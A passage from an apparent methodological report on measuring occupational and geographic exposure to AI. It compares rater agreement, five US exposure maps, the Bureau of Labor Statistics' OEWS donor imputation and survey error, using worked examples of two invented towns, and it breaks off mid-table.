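Exposure scores agree much more on how occupations rank than on their level of exposure. The nine raters in Henseke and colleagues' study differed widely on how many jobs were highly exposed, but the rank correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. All nine placed storage, process plant and construction laborers among the lowest-ranked occupations.

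Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". That is hard to reconcile with Ogut and Yin, who report correlations above 0.88 between the same four models' occupation scores. Their figure is also closer to what others have found. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, compared three newer models and found correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 with its main rater. The models' average scores still differed, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 on its scale.

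Averaging several raters helps as well. If one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ comparable ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

For the nine raters, the reliability of a single rater's scores, $R$, is 0.75. Averaging three raters' scores would raise reliability to 0.90, and averaging all nine raises it to 0.96, the figure Henseke and colleagues report. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to score Chinese job adverts. Reliability for exposure to language models rose from 0.81 for a single model to at least 0.95 for all fourteen together.

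But averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. Henseke and colleagues warn that language models were probably trained on much of the same writing about AI and jobs, so they may all make the same mistake, which comparing their scores wouldn't reveal. Yin and colleagues go further and call the approach circular, because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' median of its three theoretical sources has a similar weakness, because two of them apply Eloundou's rubric, one with the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. If those two agree and Felten's score is far from both, the median will be one of their scores.

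Another approach, partial identification, replaces a single estimate with the range of values that the data and a stated assumption allow. Ogut and Yin start by dividing the scores into two groups and averaging each group. Call the averages $M_1$ and $M_2$, and the outcome $Y$. If each average is a scaled version of true exposure plus its own independent error, then

$$\beta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, M_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, M_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2)}$$

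where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and true exposure has a variance of 1. The unknown scales cancel, and the independent errors drop out. The raters' scales may also be curved, so that a rater separates low-exposure jobs more finely than high-exposure ones, for instance. Ogut and Yin estimate how curved they could be and widen the answer accordingly.

They applied this to the five scores that shared a common factor, using US employment data from 2015 to 2024. Used separately, the scores gave estimates from −0.262 to −0.197, and the combined estimate was −0.239. Allowing for curvature added a margin of only 1.23% of the combined estimate in either direction, so disagreement about scale hardly matters for this group of scores.

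Other uncertainties matter far more. With ordinary sampling error included, the range runs from −0.419 to −0.064. When Ogut and Yin left out the COVID years, the estimate became 0.042 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They don't interpret the estimate as the effect of AI, and the narrow band is no reason to do so. This method also wouldn't remove an error shared by all the scores.

The equivalent correction for usage data is to reweight the scores so that each occupation counts according to its share of the workforce. Reweighting shrank Yin and Ogut's employment estimate by 93% for the score based on Claude and by 42% for the one based on Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, which is valid only if the tasks people bring to the platform are skewed in the same direction as the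 occupations. Nobody can check this with current data.

Some findings don't depend on which model rates exposure. Henseke and colleagues found that, whichever model supplied the ratings, pay in more exposed British occupations fell relative to others after 2022, by 1.8% to 2.2% for a typical gap in exposure. The decline had begun before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause.

### The two towns under method 2

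Suppose method 2 gives clerical work 0.4 and professional work 0.6, the reverse of method 1, and leaves manual work at 0.1. The towns' job shares stay the same.

| Occupation | National score, method 1 | National score, method 2 | Town A: share × method 2 score | Town B: share × method 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Professional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
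| Manual | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.065 |
| Local exposure average | | | **0.24** | **0.255** |

Town A led Town B by 0.055 under method 1 and now trails it by 0.015. The clerical score fell by 0.2 and the professional score rose by 0.2, so the changes cancel in a simple average of the three occupations but not in the town scores. Town A loses 0.06 on its clerical jobs and gains 0.02 on its professional ones, while Town B loses 0.02 and gains 0.05.

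Two methods could realistically disagree about how exposed professional and clerical jobs are. In Henseke and colleagues' study, all nine raters rated skilled trades and manual work well below office work, but two of them reversed the order of the top two groups, one of which includes clerical workers. Mouchel and colleagues found that fitting their index to Claude usage moved exposure toward legal, financial and analytical work. Yin and Ogut's reweighting moved it the other way and raised office clerks by 132 places in the ranking.

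Even if two methods ranked occupations identically, they could disagree about which town is more exposed, because a town's average depends on the size of the scores. If method 2 had given clerical work 0.5 instead of 0.4, professional work would still rank first, but Town A would again have the higher average, 0.27 against 0.265.

Averaging the two methods gives 0.26 for Town A and 0.24 for Town B. The average is a sensible compromise if both methods are meant to measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated. If method 1 measures what AI could do and method 2 measures what people use it for, the average measures neither. In her IZA World of Labor piece, Yin recommends publishing the range across methods instead, here 0.24 to 0.28 for Town A and 0.225 to 0.255 for Town B. The ranges overlap, so these scores don't show which town is more exposed.

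## Do maps of exposed places agree with one another?

The five best-known maps of AI exposure all rank San Jose, California, or the area around it, at or near the top. They agree much less about places in the middle, and a sixth map, which scores exposure to robots, nearly reverses their rankings.

### Five maps and what went into them

The oldest of these maps is the county index of Felten and colleagues. They averaged their occupation scores within each industry, then averaged the industry scores within each county, weighting each industry by its number of jobs there in 2019. Because they did not use local counts of occupations, the index treats a rural hospital as if it had the same mix of nurses, clerks and cleaners as the average American hospital.

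Brookings combined Eloundou and colleagues' task labels with local employment by occupation. According to its article, generative AI could change at least half of the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. Its method note instead describes a local exposure average and mentions no cutoff. The two measures might rank places in much the same order, but an official who quoted the 43% could easily describe it wrongly.

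Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, made a second county map for Brookings using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Their aim was to compare exposure with votes, but their figures can also be used to rank counties by exposure.

Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, introduced the American AI Jobs Risk Index in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026). The group publishes both an exposure score and a predicted job loss for each area. The exposure score combines three older ones. When an occupation has all three, the weights are 46% for Eloundou and colleagues' labels, 36% for a 2018 rating of how well machine learning suits each work activity, and 18% for an early score by Felten and colleagues. Digital Planet's average exposure score for Abilene, Texas, is 0.50.

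The job-loss figures come from records of Claude and Copilot use instead. Digital Planet assumed that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated and moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve. A task that is 1% automated moves to 60%, and one that is 10% automated moves to 94%. Digital Planet then reduced the predicted losses for physical jobs, to zero for the most physical ones, which accounts for some of the contrast between office cities and factory towns.

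In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab scored 386 metropolitan areas for AI exposure. It used ratings of almost 2,900 workplace skills to estimate the share of each sector's skills that AI could largely or fully take over. It then weighted the sectors by job postings, so each area's score reflects the jobs employers are advertising there, which may differ from the jobs people already hold.

| Map | National score | Local job data | Areas | High | Low |
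|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | AI-related abilities, averaged by industry | Jobs by industry, 2019 | Counties | Boston–Washington corridor, San Francisco Bay Area | Rural counties on average, with exceptions in Iowa |
| Brookings | Eloundou and colleagues' labels | Jobs by occupation | Counties, metros | San Jose, 43% | Las Vegas, 31%; Mono County, California, 26.7% |
| Muro and colleagues | Claude use | Jobs by occupation | Counties, states | New York County, Santa Clara County (San Jose) | Nevada, last among states |
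| Digital Planet, job loss | Claude and Copilot use, reduced for physical jobs | Jobs by occupation, May 2024 | Metros, nonmetropolitan areas, states | San Jose, 9.9% | Eagle Pass, Texas; Kokomo, Indiana |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | AI-exposed skills, by sector | Job postings, year to May 2026 | Metros | San Jose, 59; Seattle, 57 | Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, about 40 |

The maps share some of their data. Eloundou and colleagues' labels make up the whole Brookings score and nearly half of Digital Planet's exposure score, while Digital Planet's job-loss figures and the map by Muro and colleagues both use Claude records. Five maps with San Jose near the top are therefore weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

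### The same places on different maps

San Jose ranks first of 386 metros on Hiring Lab's list and first on Digital Planet's. The Fletcher School at Tufts, which houses Digital Planet, reports that 9.9% of San Jose's jobs are at risk. Brookings puts Santa Clara County, which includes the city, at 42.8%, the top of the range for California.

Washington, D.C., ranks third on Hiring Lab's list with a score of 54, and Brookings names it among the metros likely to see the heaviest involvement with AI. Its figure on Digital Planet's index depends on where the boundary is drawn. The District of Columbia ranks first among the states and similar areas, with 11.3% of jobs at risk. The Washington metro, which includes the suburbs, must be below the 9.9% of San Jose, which leads all the metros. Including the suburbs therefore lowers the figure by at least 1.4 points, in an index whose national average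 is about 6%.

New York ranks eighth on Hiring Lab's list, at about 49. Digital Planet ranks it first by number of jobs at risk, with more than 600,000. That is about 7% of the roughly 9 million jobs Digital Planet counted there, only slightly above the national share, so New York's first place mostly reflects its size.

Brookings and Digital Planet both rank Durham, North Carolina, near the top, but it is missing from Hiring Lab's top ten, which includes Los Angeles and Huntsville, Alabama. Hiring Lab's use of job postings may explain some of the difference, since a research lab whose staff rarely leave would employ many exposed workers but advertise few exposed jobs.

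Las Vegas is one of the less exposed metros on the Brookings map, and Nevada is the least exposed state on the map by Muro and colleagues. But Las Vegas is not in Hiring Lab's bottom five, and the lowest states on Digital Planet's index are Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana. Nevada's last place doesn't mean much, because Muro and colleagues put Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota all between 10% and 11%, a difference of at most one percentage point.

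### Why the map turned over

Before chatbots, similar calculations identified different places as most exposed. *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (2017) multiplied Frey and Osborne's occupation scores by each metro's job shares and found that automation would affect small cities more than large ones. Brookings had also found that automation fell hardest on small, less-educated communities, for example in the South and the industrial Midwest. It now expects the geography of generative AI to be "exactly opposite".

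Such a reversal more likely comes from the change in scores than from office work moving to big cities and factory work to small towns, because local job mixes change slowly while the scores changed completely. A resort town with many cooks, for example, drops down the ranking when usage data replace Frey and Osborne's scores, even if the cooks all stay in the same jobs.

The cleanest test is to map the same places and change only the exposure score, as *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) in effect does. It follows the method of Felten and colleagues, including Seamans, but replaces AI applications such as translation with 16 robot capabilities such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to the 52 abilities in O*NET. The paper then averages the scores by industry and by county, using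 2019 employment, and shows the robot and AI maps side by side.

Sartor and colleagues used the same job counts to map exposure to robots and exposure to AI, but the two maps have different hot spots. A change in where people work therefore can't explain the difference. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low exposure to robots, and 58% are in industries with high exposure to AI. Across 22 broad job families, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.93, so ranking the families by AI exposure nearly reverses their ranking by robot exposure. Construction and extraction jobs are the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, while computer and mathematical jobs are the least exposed to robots and the most exposed to AI.

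State rankings reverse too. Wyoming and North Dakota, near the bottom of the ranking by Muro and colleagues, have the largest shares of workers in industries highly exposed to robots, at 31% and 28%. The District of Columbia has the smallest, at 7%. Brookings expects the communities hit hardest by past automation to be the most insulated from the risks of AI. That may be right for software that writes and codes, but it would be a poor guide for Wyoming if robots improved quickly. Sartor and colleagues describe their robot-exposure scores as an upper bound, because the scores leave out cost, safety rules and what current robots can do.

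### Why places differ less than occupations

Digital Planet predicts that writers and authors will lose 57% of their jobs and some physical occupations will lose none. Its industry figures range from 0.6% in hotels and restaurants to 18.3% in information, and no metro exceeds 9.9%. On the first Brookings map, the average is 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones.

Averaging over a workforce causes this compression. The gap between Town A and Town B is

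$$E_A - E_B = \sum_o (s_{Ao} - s_{Bo})\,x_o$$

where $s_{Ao}$ and $s_{Bo}$ are the towns' shares of jobs in occupation $o$ and $x_o$ is its national score. Town A has 20 percentage points more clerical jobs than Town B, 15 points fewer professional jobs and 5 points fewer manual ones. If 20% of Town A's workers changed occupation, the towns would have the same job mix. Under method 1 the scores run from 0.1 to 0.6, so changing occupation can't move anyone's score by more than 0.5. The gap between the towns therefore can't exceed 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, however the jobs are arranged. The actual gap is 0.055, because most of the 20% would move from clerical to professional work, which scores only 0.2 lower.

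Real metros have more in common than these two towns. They all need teachers, nurses, cashiers and drivers, who add about the same amount to every metro's average, so only the jobs that vary from place to place can make those averages differ.

Small errors can move a place a long way in the ranking because many places have similar scores. The 2017 study ranks metros from the lowest score to the highest, and those from 101st to 137th all score between 61.32 and 62.34. Dallas–Fort Worth is 105th with 61.55. Another half point would move it past Nashville and Pittsburgh to 128th. An error of 0.05 in the score of one occupational group, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be enough to cause this shift if the group's share of jobs in Dallas were 10 percentage points above the average for other metros. AI models that rate the same tasks often disagree by more than 0.05.

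The scores on Hiring Lab's list are just as close together. San Jose scores about 10 points above the tenth-ranked metro, and the other 376 metros fall within the next 9 points, roughly 40 per point. San Jose would probably stay first after any reasonable change to the method, but a metro ranked 180th could move dozens of places.

Maps tend to make this crowding hard to see. Sartor and colleagues, for example, rescale their county scores so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 1. A county one unit above average then gets the same color whether the original differences were large or tiny. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing two indices with different units, but it means that a dark county may differ very little from a pale one next to it.

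### The tiny county near the top

Averaging narrows the differences only when there are many jobs to average. Theodore reported in *Measuring AI Exposure by Job, Geography*, an article from the mapping software company Esri, that Wheeler County, Oregon, has the highest AI exposure for hundreds of miles in any direction. The county has 1,465 people spread over 1,715 square miles, according to the Oregon Department of Energy's *Wheeler County* (2020).

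The ranking comes from the county index of Felten and colleagues. Theodore attributes it to the county's mix of occupations, but the index uses industries, so Wheeler's score depends on which industries had reported jobs there in 2019. Sartor and colleagues explain that only a few industries have usable figures in thinly populated counties, so a single industry can dominate the score. The most extreme values on their robot map come from small rural counties. The small number of industries with usable figures probably explains Wheeler's place on the AI map too.

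Suppose a county has 100 office jobs in an industry that scores 1 and 50 construction jobs in an industry that scores −1.5. Its average score is (100 − 75) / 150, or 0.17. If the construction figures are missing, the average rises to 1, which makes an ordinary county look like a center of office work.

Data USA's *Wheeler County, OR* reports 590 employed people in 2024, including 86 in public administration, 72 in construction and 72 in health care and social assistance. Several kinds of construction contractor are among the 20 least exposed industries in Felten and colleagues' own list, so this doesn't look like the workforce of a regional hot spot for AI exposure. The county has so few workers that ten people changing industry would shift 1.7% of its employment.

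The newer rankings don't settle the question. Hiring Lab covers only metros. Digital Planet groups rural counties into larger nonmetropolitan areas, which is sensible but also removes most of the strange results. Social Explorer's index covers neighborhoods as small as a few blocks, but the company warns that its workplace figures get noisy in places with few jobs or employers.

### What a correlation of 0.93 can hide

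There is also good evidence that the maps agree. Yao and Shanoyan (2026), in *Measuring AI exposure in U.S. agri-food labor markets*, scored every US county with a different method. They used the broad occupation groups in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, because detailed occupation data are often unavailable for rural counties. At state level, their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with an established task-based measure. Exposure was lower in more rural counties and generally lower in counties that depend on farming, mining or manufacturing, which matches the general pattern on the other AI maps.

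International rankings also hold up well. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimated exposure for 141 countries and found that their order stayed highly stable when it used other occupation scores. But job mixes differ far more between countries than between American states. The paper estimates exposure at 0.189 for Afghanistan and 0.333 for Germany, so an error of a few hundredths would not change their order.

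The 0.93 is good support for a statement such as "Massachusetts is more exposed than Mississippi", but much weaker support for ranking single counties, because errors that cancel out across a state can be large in each of its counties.

Invented numbers show how large. Suppose exposure has a variance of 1 between states and 3 between the counties of a state. A second method gives each county the same score plus a random disagreement with a variance of 10, and each state has 60 counties of equal size. The correlations between the two methods are then

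$$r_{\text{county}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+3}{1+3+10}} = 0.53 \qquad r_{\text{state}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+3/60}{1+3/60+10/60}} = 0.93$$

The methods would agree well about states and rather poorly about counties. The true county figure is probably higher than 0.53, since neighboring counties often have similar jobs and the two methods would disagree about them in similar ways. Those disagreements would cancel less than random ones when averaged across a state, so a state correlation of 0.93 would leave less room for large disagreements within each state. But states have a few big counties and many small ones, and a state average weighted by jobs mostly describes the big ones. The two methods could disagree completely about a small county such as Wheeler without visibly changing Oregon's figure.

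Broad occupation groups could cause this kind of local disagreement. The federal classification puts farmers and ranchers who run their own operations in the management group. A method that gives the whole group one score would give a rancher the same score as a bank manager, unless the researchers corrected for it. This would barely change the estimate for Texas as a whole, but it could greatly change the estimate for a county where a quarter of the workers raise cattle.

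Even if two methods' county scores had a correlation of 0.93, many counties would rank quite differently under each. If scores follow a bell curve, predicting one method's score from the other's leaves a typical error of 0.37 standard deviations. An error of that size would move a state in the middle of the ranking about seven places out of 50, and a county in the middle roughly 450 places out of about 3,100.

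Two places can also have similar scores for different reasons, which a correlation between scores would not reveal. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) scores states by the wage value of the skills that AI systems can match, and gives Iowa and Delaware comparable results. It also measures how concentrated each state's exposure is by adding up the squares of each industry's percentage share of the exposed wages, so a state with all its exposure in one industry would score 10,000. Iowa scores 1,463, one of the most diversified profiles in the country. Delaware scores 1,741 because much of its exposure is in finance. Delaware could therefore start with its banks, but Iowa would have to work with many industries at once.

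## How well are local jobs by occupation counted?

A state like Iowa has enough workers for a survey to measure its mix of jobs fairly well, but for a town, the job shares in the exposure formula are rough estimates. In the United States, these shares are usually based on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with state agencies. The survey asks employers how many people they have in each of about 830 occupations, and no other source regularly covers the whole country in that much detail. But for most jobs the bureau has no usable answer from the employer, so it predicts what the workers do from the answers of similar employers, often in other towns.

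### Answers from one establishment in twelve

The bureau draws its sample from a list of about 8.8 million establishments, which are single workplaces such as a shop or factory. The list comes from unemployment insurance reports, which give each establishment's industry, location and headcount but not its workers' occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts about 187,000 establishments every May and November and combines six of these rounds into one set of estimates. The combined sample has about 1.1 million establishments, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. The bureau includes all of the largest employers once every three years and selects smaller ones at random, with a higher chance of selection for those with more staff. About 1,063,000 of the sampled establishments were still open and within the survey's scope, and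 704,000 of these (66.2%) responded.

That is 8% of the establishments on the list, though they employ far more than 8% of workers. The bureau uses an establishment's own answer only if its industry, ownership and area match the insurance records and its headcount is within 50% of the recorded one or differs from it by fewer than five jobs. For all the others, it predicts a staffing pattern, which is the share of workers in each occupation. Most of these establishments never received the questionnaire, some did not answer it, and some have changed too much since answering.

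### How the bureau chooses donors

To predict a staffing pattern, the bureau typically finds ten respondents that resemble the establishment, which it calls donors, and averages their patterns. Each possible donor gets five scores between 0 and 1, which the bureau multiplies together:

$$S = S_E \times S_T \times S_I \times S_O \times S_A$$

| Score | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_E$ | Number of employees | 1 minus the difference between the two headcounts divided by their sum |
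| $S_T$ | Age of the donor's answer | 1 for the latest round, less 1/6 for each round further back |
| $S_I$ | Detailed industry | 1 if the same, 0.25 if not |
| $S_O$ | Ownership, such as private or local government | 1 if the same, 0.5 if not |
| $S_A$ | Area | 1 if the same; within the state, 0.75 if both areas are metropolitan or both are not, and 0.5 if only one is; 0.25 for another state |

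The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey Methods and Reliability Statement* for May 2023 gives an example of scoring a possible donor for an establishment that needs a staffing pattern. The establishment has 15 employees and the donor has 20, which gives 1 − 5/35 = 0.857 for size. Both are private (1). The donor answered two rounds ago (0.667), belongs to a different detailed industry (0.25) and is in the same state but in the other kind of area (0.5). Its overall score is 0.857 × 0.667 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.0714.

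A donor's weight in the prediction is its score divided by the total score of all the chosen donors. If nine other donors scored 0.9 each, this donor would get less than 1% of the weight.

The latest release uses the same method, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced with its May 2021 estimates and has since revised only in how it handles wages. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, dated May 15, 2026, reports that the 2025 government shutdown delayed data collection but required no change in procedure.

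A donor in another metro area of the same state keeps 75% of its score, while one in the wrong detailed industry keeps 25%. The bureau describes location as less important than industry, but an out-of-state donor loses as much as one in the wrong industry. The penalty for a difference in size is gradual, so a donor with twice the staff keeps two-thirds of its score and one with three times the staff keeps half.

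The order of the search matters at least as much as the scores. The bureau first looks in the same area for donors with the same industry and ownership and a headcount within 10%, then within 20%. If it finds fewer than ten, it searches the whole state using the same criteria. It then accepts donors of any size from a broader industry group, and it turns to other states last. The method can therefore choose a firm of similar size elsewhere in the state over a smaller one nearby.

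### How much of the local mix comes from elsewhere

Dey, Piccone and Miller (2019), in *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program*, tried the method on data for May 2016. They had to predict the staffing of establishments with about 95 million of the 137 million jobs in the estimates. Only 19% of these jobs were in establishments whose donors all came from their own area. For the other 77 million, more than half of all jobs, the search went beyond the local area, though some of the donors could still have been local. Still, 99.3% of the predicted jobs had donors from the same state.

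The share of borrowed staffing is probably higher now, because the current rules call for ten donors, while the search in the test could stop at five.

One of their examples is an establishment with 100 workers in the Allentown area of Pennsylvania. They added noise to the figures to protect the employers. Four of its five donors are in other metro areas and supply 77% of the prediction. The Allentown donor has only 45 workers, so it counts for less than a Lancaster donor with 101. One occupation makes up 31% of the Allentown donor's staff and between 0% and 38% of the others'. Its predicted share at the 100-worker establishment is 22%.

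Establishments that need a prediction and have the same size, industry, ownership and area get the same predicted mix of jobs. Two such insurance agencies with 15 employees each would get the same prediction even if one mainly processed claims and the other mainly sold policies in person.

This can hide differences between towns. Suppose Town A and Town B had the same industries and the same sizes of employer, and Town A had more clerical jobs only because its employers organized their work differently. If the bureau predicted half of the jobs in each town from the same donors elsewhere in the state, the predicted half would have the same mix of occupations in both towns. The published gap in exposure would then be about half the true gap of 0.055.

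That case is harsh because towns usually differ in their industries too, and the method preserves those differences by using every establishment's industry and headcount. It also has a good chance of getting staffing data directly from a town's largest employer, since the bureau contacts all of the largest employers. But if Town A's main office employer didn't respond, the method would estimate its staffing from other offices, perhaps in the state capital.

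Borrowing also has benefits. A synthetic estimate assumes that a relation found in a larger population also holds locally. Li's *Small Area Modeling Research for the Occupational Employment Survey* examined such estimates for the bureau because the sample could give reliable direct estimates only for large areas. Dey and colleagues report that the current method had smaller errors than its predecessor in simulations. In the 2016 data, it also gave lower standard errors for at least three-quarters of estimates for single occupations in metro areas.

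The choice of method still makes a big difference locally. Dey and colleagues compared their results with the official figures for the same month, which applied the older method to the same survey. For broad occupational groups nationally, nine in ten differences were between −2.7% and +1.2%. For single occupations in single metro areas, the corresponding range was −37% to +66%. Half of these metro differences were about 30 jobs or fewer in either direction, and many would barely affect an exposure average. For example, reclassifying 30 payroll clerks as bookkeeping clerks changes the average little if both occupations have similar scores.

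The bureau publishes a standard error with each estimate, which it calculates by repeating the whole estimation on 300 resamples of its data. The standard error reflects chance differences in which employers were sampled, but not any bias that arises because a town's employers are unlike their donors. In its studies, the bureau found this bias small enough to ignore, but sizable errors are still possible in unusual towns. For example, a method could understate clerical work in the few towns that specialize in it, overstate it slightly everywhere else, and still appear unbiased on average.

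The answers are also up to three years old. The May 2025 estimates include a survey round with a reference date of November 12, 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Older answers from donors get less weight, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that sudden changes show up only gradually and discourages comparisons over time. If a town's insurers replaced half their clerks with software last year, its OEWS job mix might not fully reflect that for some time.

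### Missing workers and missing counties

The bureau withholds local estimates that could identify an employer or that are too unreliable. In the May 2016 data for Knoxville, Tennessee, more than a third of detailed occupations had no employment figure, according to Chmura, a company that sells labor market data. Such gaps distort an exposure average just as missing industry figures do. If the figure for clerical jobs were missing, Town B would score 0.183 instead of 0.225.

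The OEWS leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of farming. Chmura estimated that the counts miss about 20% of dentists and lawyers and over half of real estate sales agents. These gaps can make a town's average exposure look too high or too low. Suppose the survey covered only 80% of Town A's workers, and the other 20% were farmers with a score of 0.1. The town's average would be 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.244, instead of the 0.28 calculated from the survey. In a resort town with many self-employed real estate agents, the survey would understate exposure if agents scored above the local average.

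The survey also has no county figures, except for metro areas that consist of a single county. It covers about 530 areas, and in 2018 the bureau merged some rural areas, reducing their number from 167 to 134. Even these groups of counties can be too small for reliable estimates. Southwest Alabama, with twelve counties, had an estimated 1,650 elementary school teachers in 2013, 1,940 in 2014 and 1,180 in 2015. For 2014 the relative standard error (the standard error as a percentage of the estimate) was 26%, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 951 to 2,929 teachers. Chmura, which sells a rival product, admits that it cherry-picked this example, and the current method should produce smaller swings.

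Anyone who publishes an exposure figure for a rural county must therefore get its occupational mix some other way. Lightcast's *Occupation Employment Process* describes the data company's method. Lightcast takes the number of jobs in each of the county's industries from insurance records and multiplies it by a staffing pattern, which is the share of an industry's jobs in each occupation. If 10% of hospital jobs were clerical, 500 hospital jobs would add 50 clerical jobs to the county's total. Lightcast starts with a national pattern and adjusts it for the region. This gives a figure for every occupation in every county, but like the county index of Felten and colleagues, it assumes that a local hospital divides up its work much as others do.

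The industry counts have gaps too, and in a mill town the missing count may well be the mill's. The Alaska Department of Labor's *Why certain employment data are suppressed* explains that agencies must withhold a count if someone could infer a single employer's data from it. They sometimes withhold another count so that nobody can work out the hidden one by subtraction.

### Where people work and where they live

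The OEWS counts jobs at the workplace. The American Community Survey collects data from households, so it includes farmers and the self-employed, and its standard tables count workers where they live.

Social Explorer's workplace and residence indices, both centered on 100, rank places differently. Among large counties, San Francisco (121.6) and Fairfax County, Virginia (121.0), rank highest by workplace. By residence, neighboring Arlington County ranks first with 151.3, because many of its residents commute to highly exposed jobs in Washington, D.C., and Fairfax drops to 13th. Scores also vary more by residence, from 75.0 in Merced County, California, to 151.3, compared with 95.2 to 121.6 by workplace. People may be more sorted by occupation where they live than where they work, but the wider range could also come from how the company scales the two indices.

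A county should use workplace figures to see which employers might change and residence figures to plan retraining for its residents. The choice matters less for a commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work.

Household surveys also have small samples. The Census Bureau publishes a 90% margin of error with its survey estimates. For places with fewer than 65,000 people, its standard tables pool five years of answers. The estimate for a single occupation in a small county can still depend on a handful of households, so researchers often use broad occupation groups instead.

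Broad occupational groups make the estimates steadier but hide some of the differences between places. If a survey combined clerical and professional workers into one office group with a score of 0.5, Town A would score 0.26 and Town B 0.24. The gap between them would shrink from 0.055 to 0.02, even if every count were correct.

Britain faces a similar tradeoff. Its local authority figures by occupation have mostly come from the Annual Population Survey, a household survey that counts people where they live. The figures come with confidence intervals. With 500 working respondents in an authority, an occupation with a 10% share would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 percentage points either way, even under simple random sampling. The census aims to count everyone, so its occupation figures are far more precise, but England and Wales held their last one in March 2021, during a lockdown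 and more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Fifty workers from each town

Suppose a survey questions 50 randomly chosen workers in each of the two invented towns and happens to find exactly the true job shares. Under method 1, the standard error of a town's exposure average is

$$SE_r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_o s_{ro}\,x_o^2 - E_r^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of workers surveyed and the other symbols are the same as in the formula for the local exposure average. For Town A this gives

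$$\sqrt{\frac{0.130 - 0.0784}{50}} = 0.032$$

and for Town B

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0825 - 0.0506}{50}} = 0.025$$

Town A therefore scores 0.28 with a standard error of 0.032, and Town B scores 0.225 with a standard error of 0.025. The gap between them is 0.055, and its standard error is 0.041, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.025 to 0.135, which includes zero, so the survey doesn't establish which town is more exposed. If the true gap is 0.055, about one survey in eleven would rank Town B as more exposed.

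To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the survey would need about 220 workers in each town. In a town with 1,000 workers, that is more than a fifth of the workforce.

This calculation understates the error in a survey of employers, because people who work in the same place tend to have similar jobs. If the 50 workers came from five employers, ten from each, and the correlation between the scores of coworkers was 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The standard error of the gap would rise from 0.041 to 0.068.

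The calculation also treats the national scores as exact. Switching to method 2 changes the gap by 0.07, more than either of these standard errors.

The OEWS tables alone aren't enough to calculate a margin of error for a real town's average exposure. They give a standard error for each occupation's job count but not the correlations between those errors. The correlations matter because a sample with too many clerks must have too few workers in some other occupation. Treating the errors in Town A's three job shares as independent would give a standard error of 0.043 for its average instead of 0.032.

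## Does the same occupation involve the same tasks everywhere?

Even with a perfect count of local jobs, the accuracy of a town's exposure average depends on how much the tasks within each occupation vary from place to place. American job ads suggest that most of the difference in work between large and small labor markets comes from their mix of occupations, and the rest from people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

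### What O*NET leaves out

O*NET's surveys are too small to easily support local versions of its national profiles. *The Geography of Job Tasks* (Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum, 2024) reports about 39 respondents per occupation for each question. The paper covers 722 commuting zones, so even if O*NET released every respondent's location, at least 683 zones would have no respondent for a given occupation.

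Assuming that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere may do little harm for food preparation workers, whose work is probably much the same in Ann Arbor as in Philadelphia. But a financial analyst in Lincoln, Nebraska, may do quite different work from one in New York City, and there is no way to check this with O*NET's data.

Scores built on O*NET miss local differences in an occupation's tasks because they use one national task list, and using an AI model or more raters to score the tasks doesn't change that. The problem is worse when researchers apply O*NET abroad. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that only a few countries regularly collect information on tasks, and that occupational structures differ between countries, especially between rich and poor ones.

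### What job ads show about large and small markets

Atalay and colleagues bought the text of online job ads posted from January 2012 to March 2017. They drew a 5% sample and dropped ads that were extremely short or long or lacked a location or occupation, which left 6.3 million ads.

They measured tasks in two ways. The first was to count words that earlier research had linked to five kinds of work, such as analytic or routine manual. An ad's analytic score is the number of different analytic words per 1,000 words of text. The second method uses no preset categories. A program picks out each verb and the noun that follows it, shortening a long phrase about commercial and residential electrical maintenance to "perform maintenance". They kept the 500 most common pairs and removed 101 that weren't tasks, such as "send resume".

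Next they sorted the commuting zones by population into ten groups with about the same number of workers. Tuscaloosa, Alabama, is typical of the bottom group, and the top group includes New York and Los Angeles. They compared the groups first across all ads and then only between ads for the same detailed occupation, adjusting for ad length both times.

| Kind of work | Largest markets compared with smallest, all jobs | Part of the gap that remains within the same occupation |
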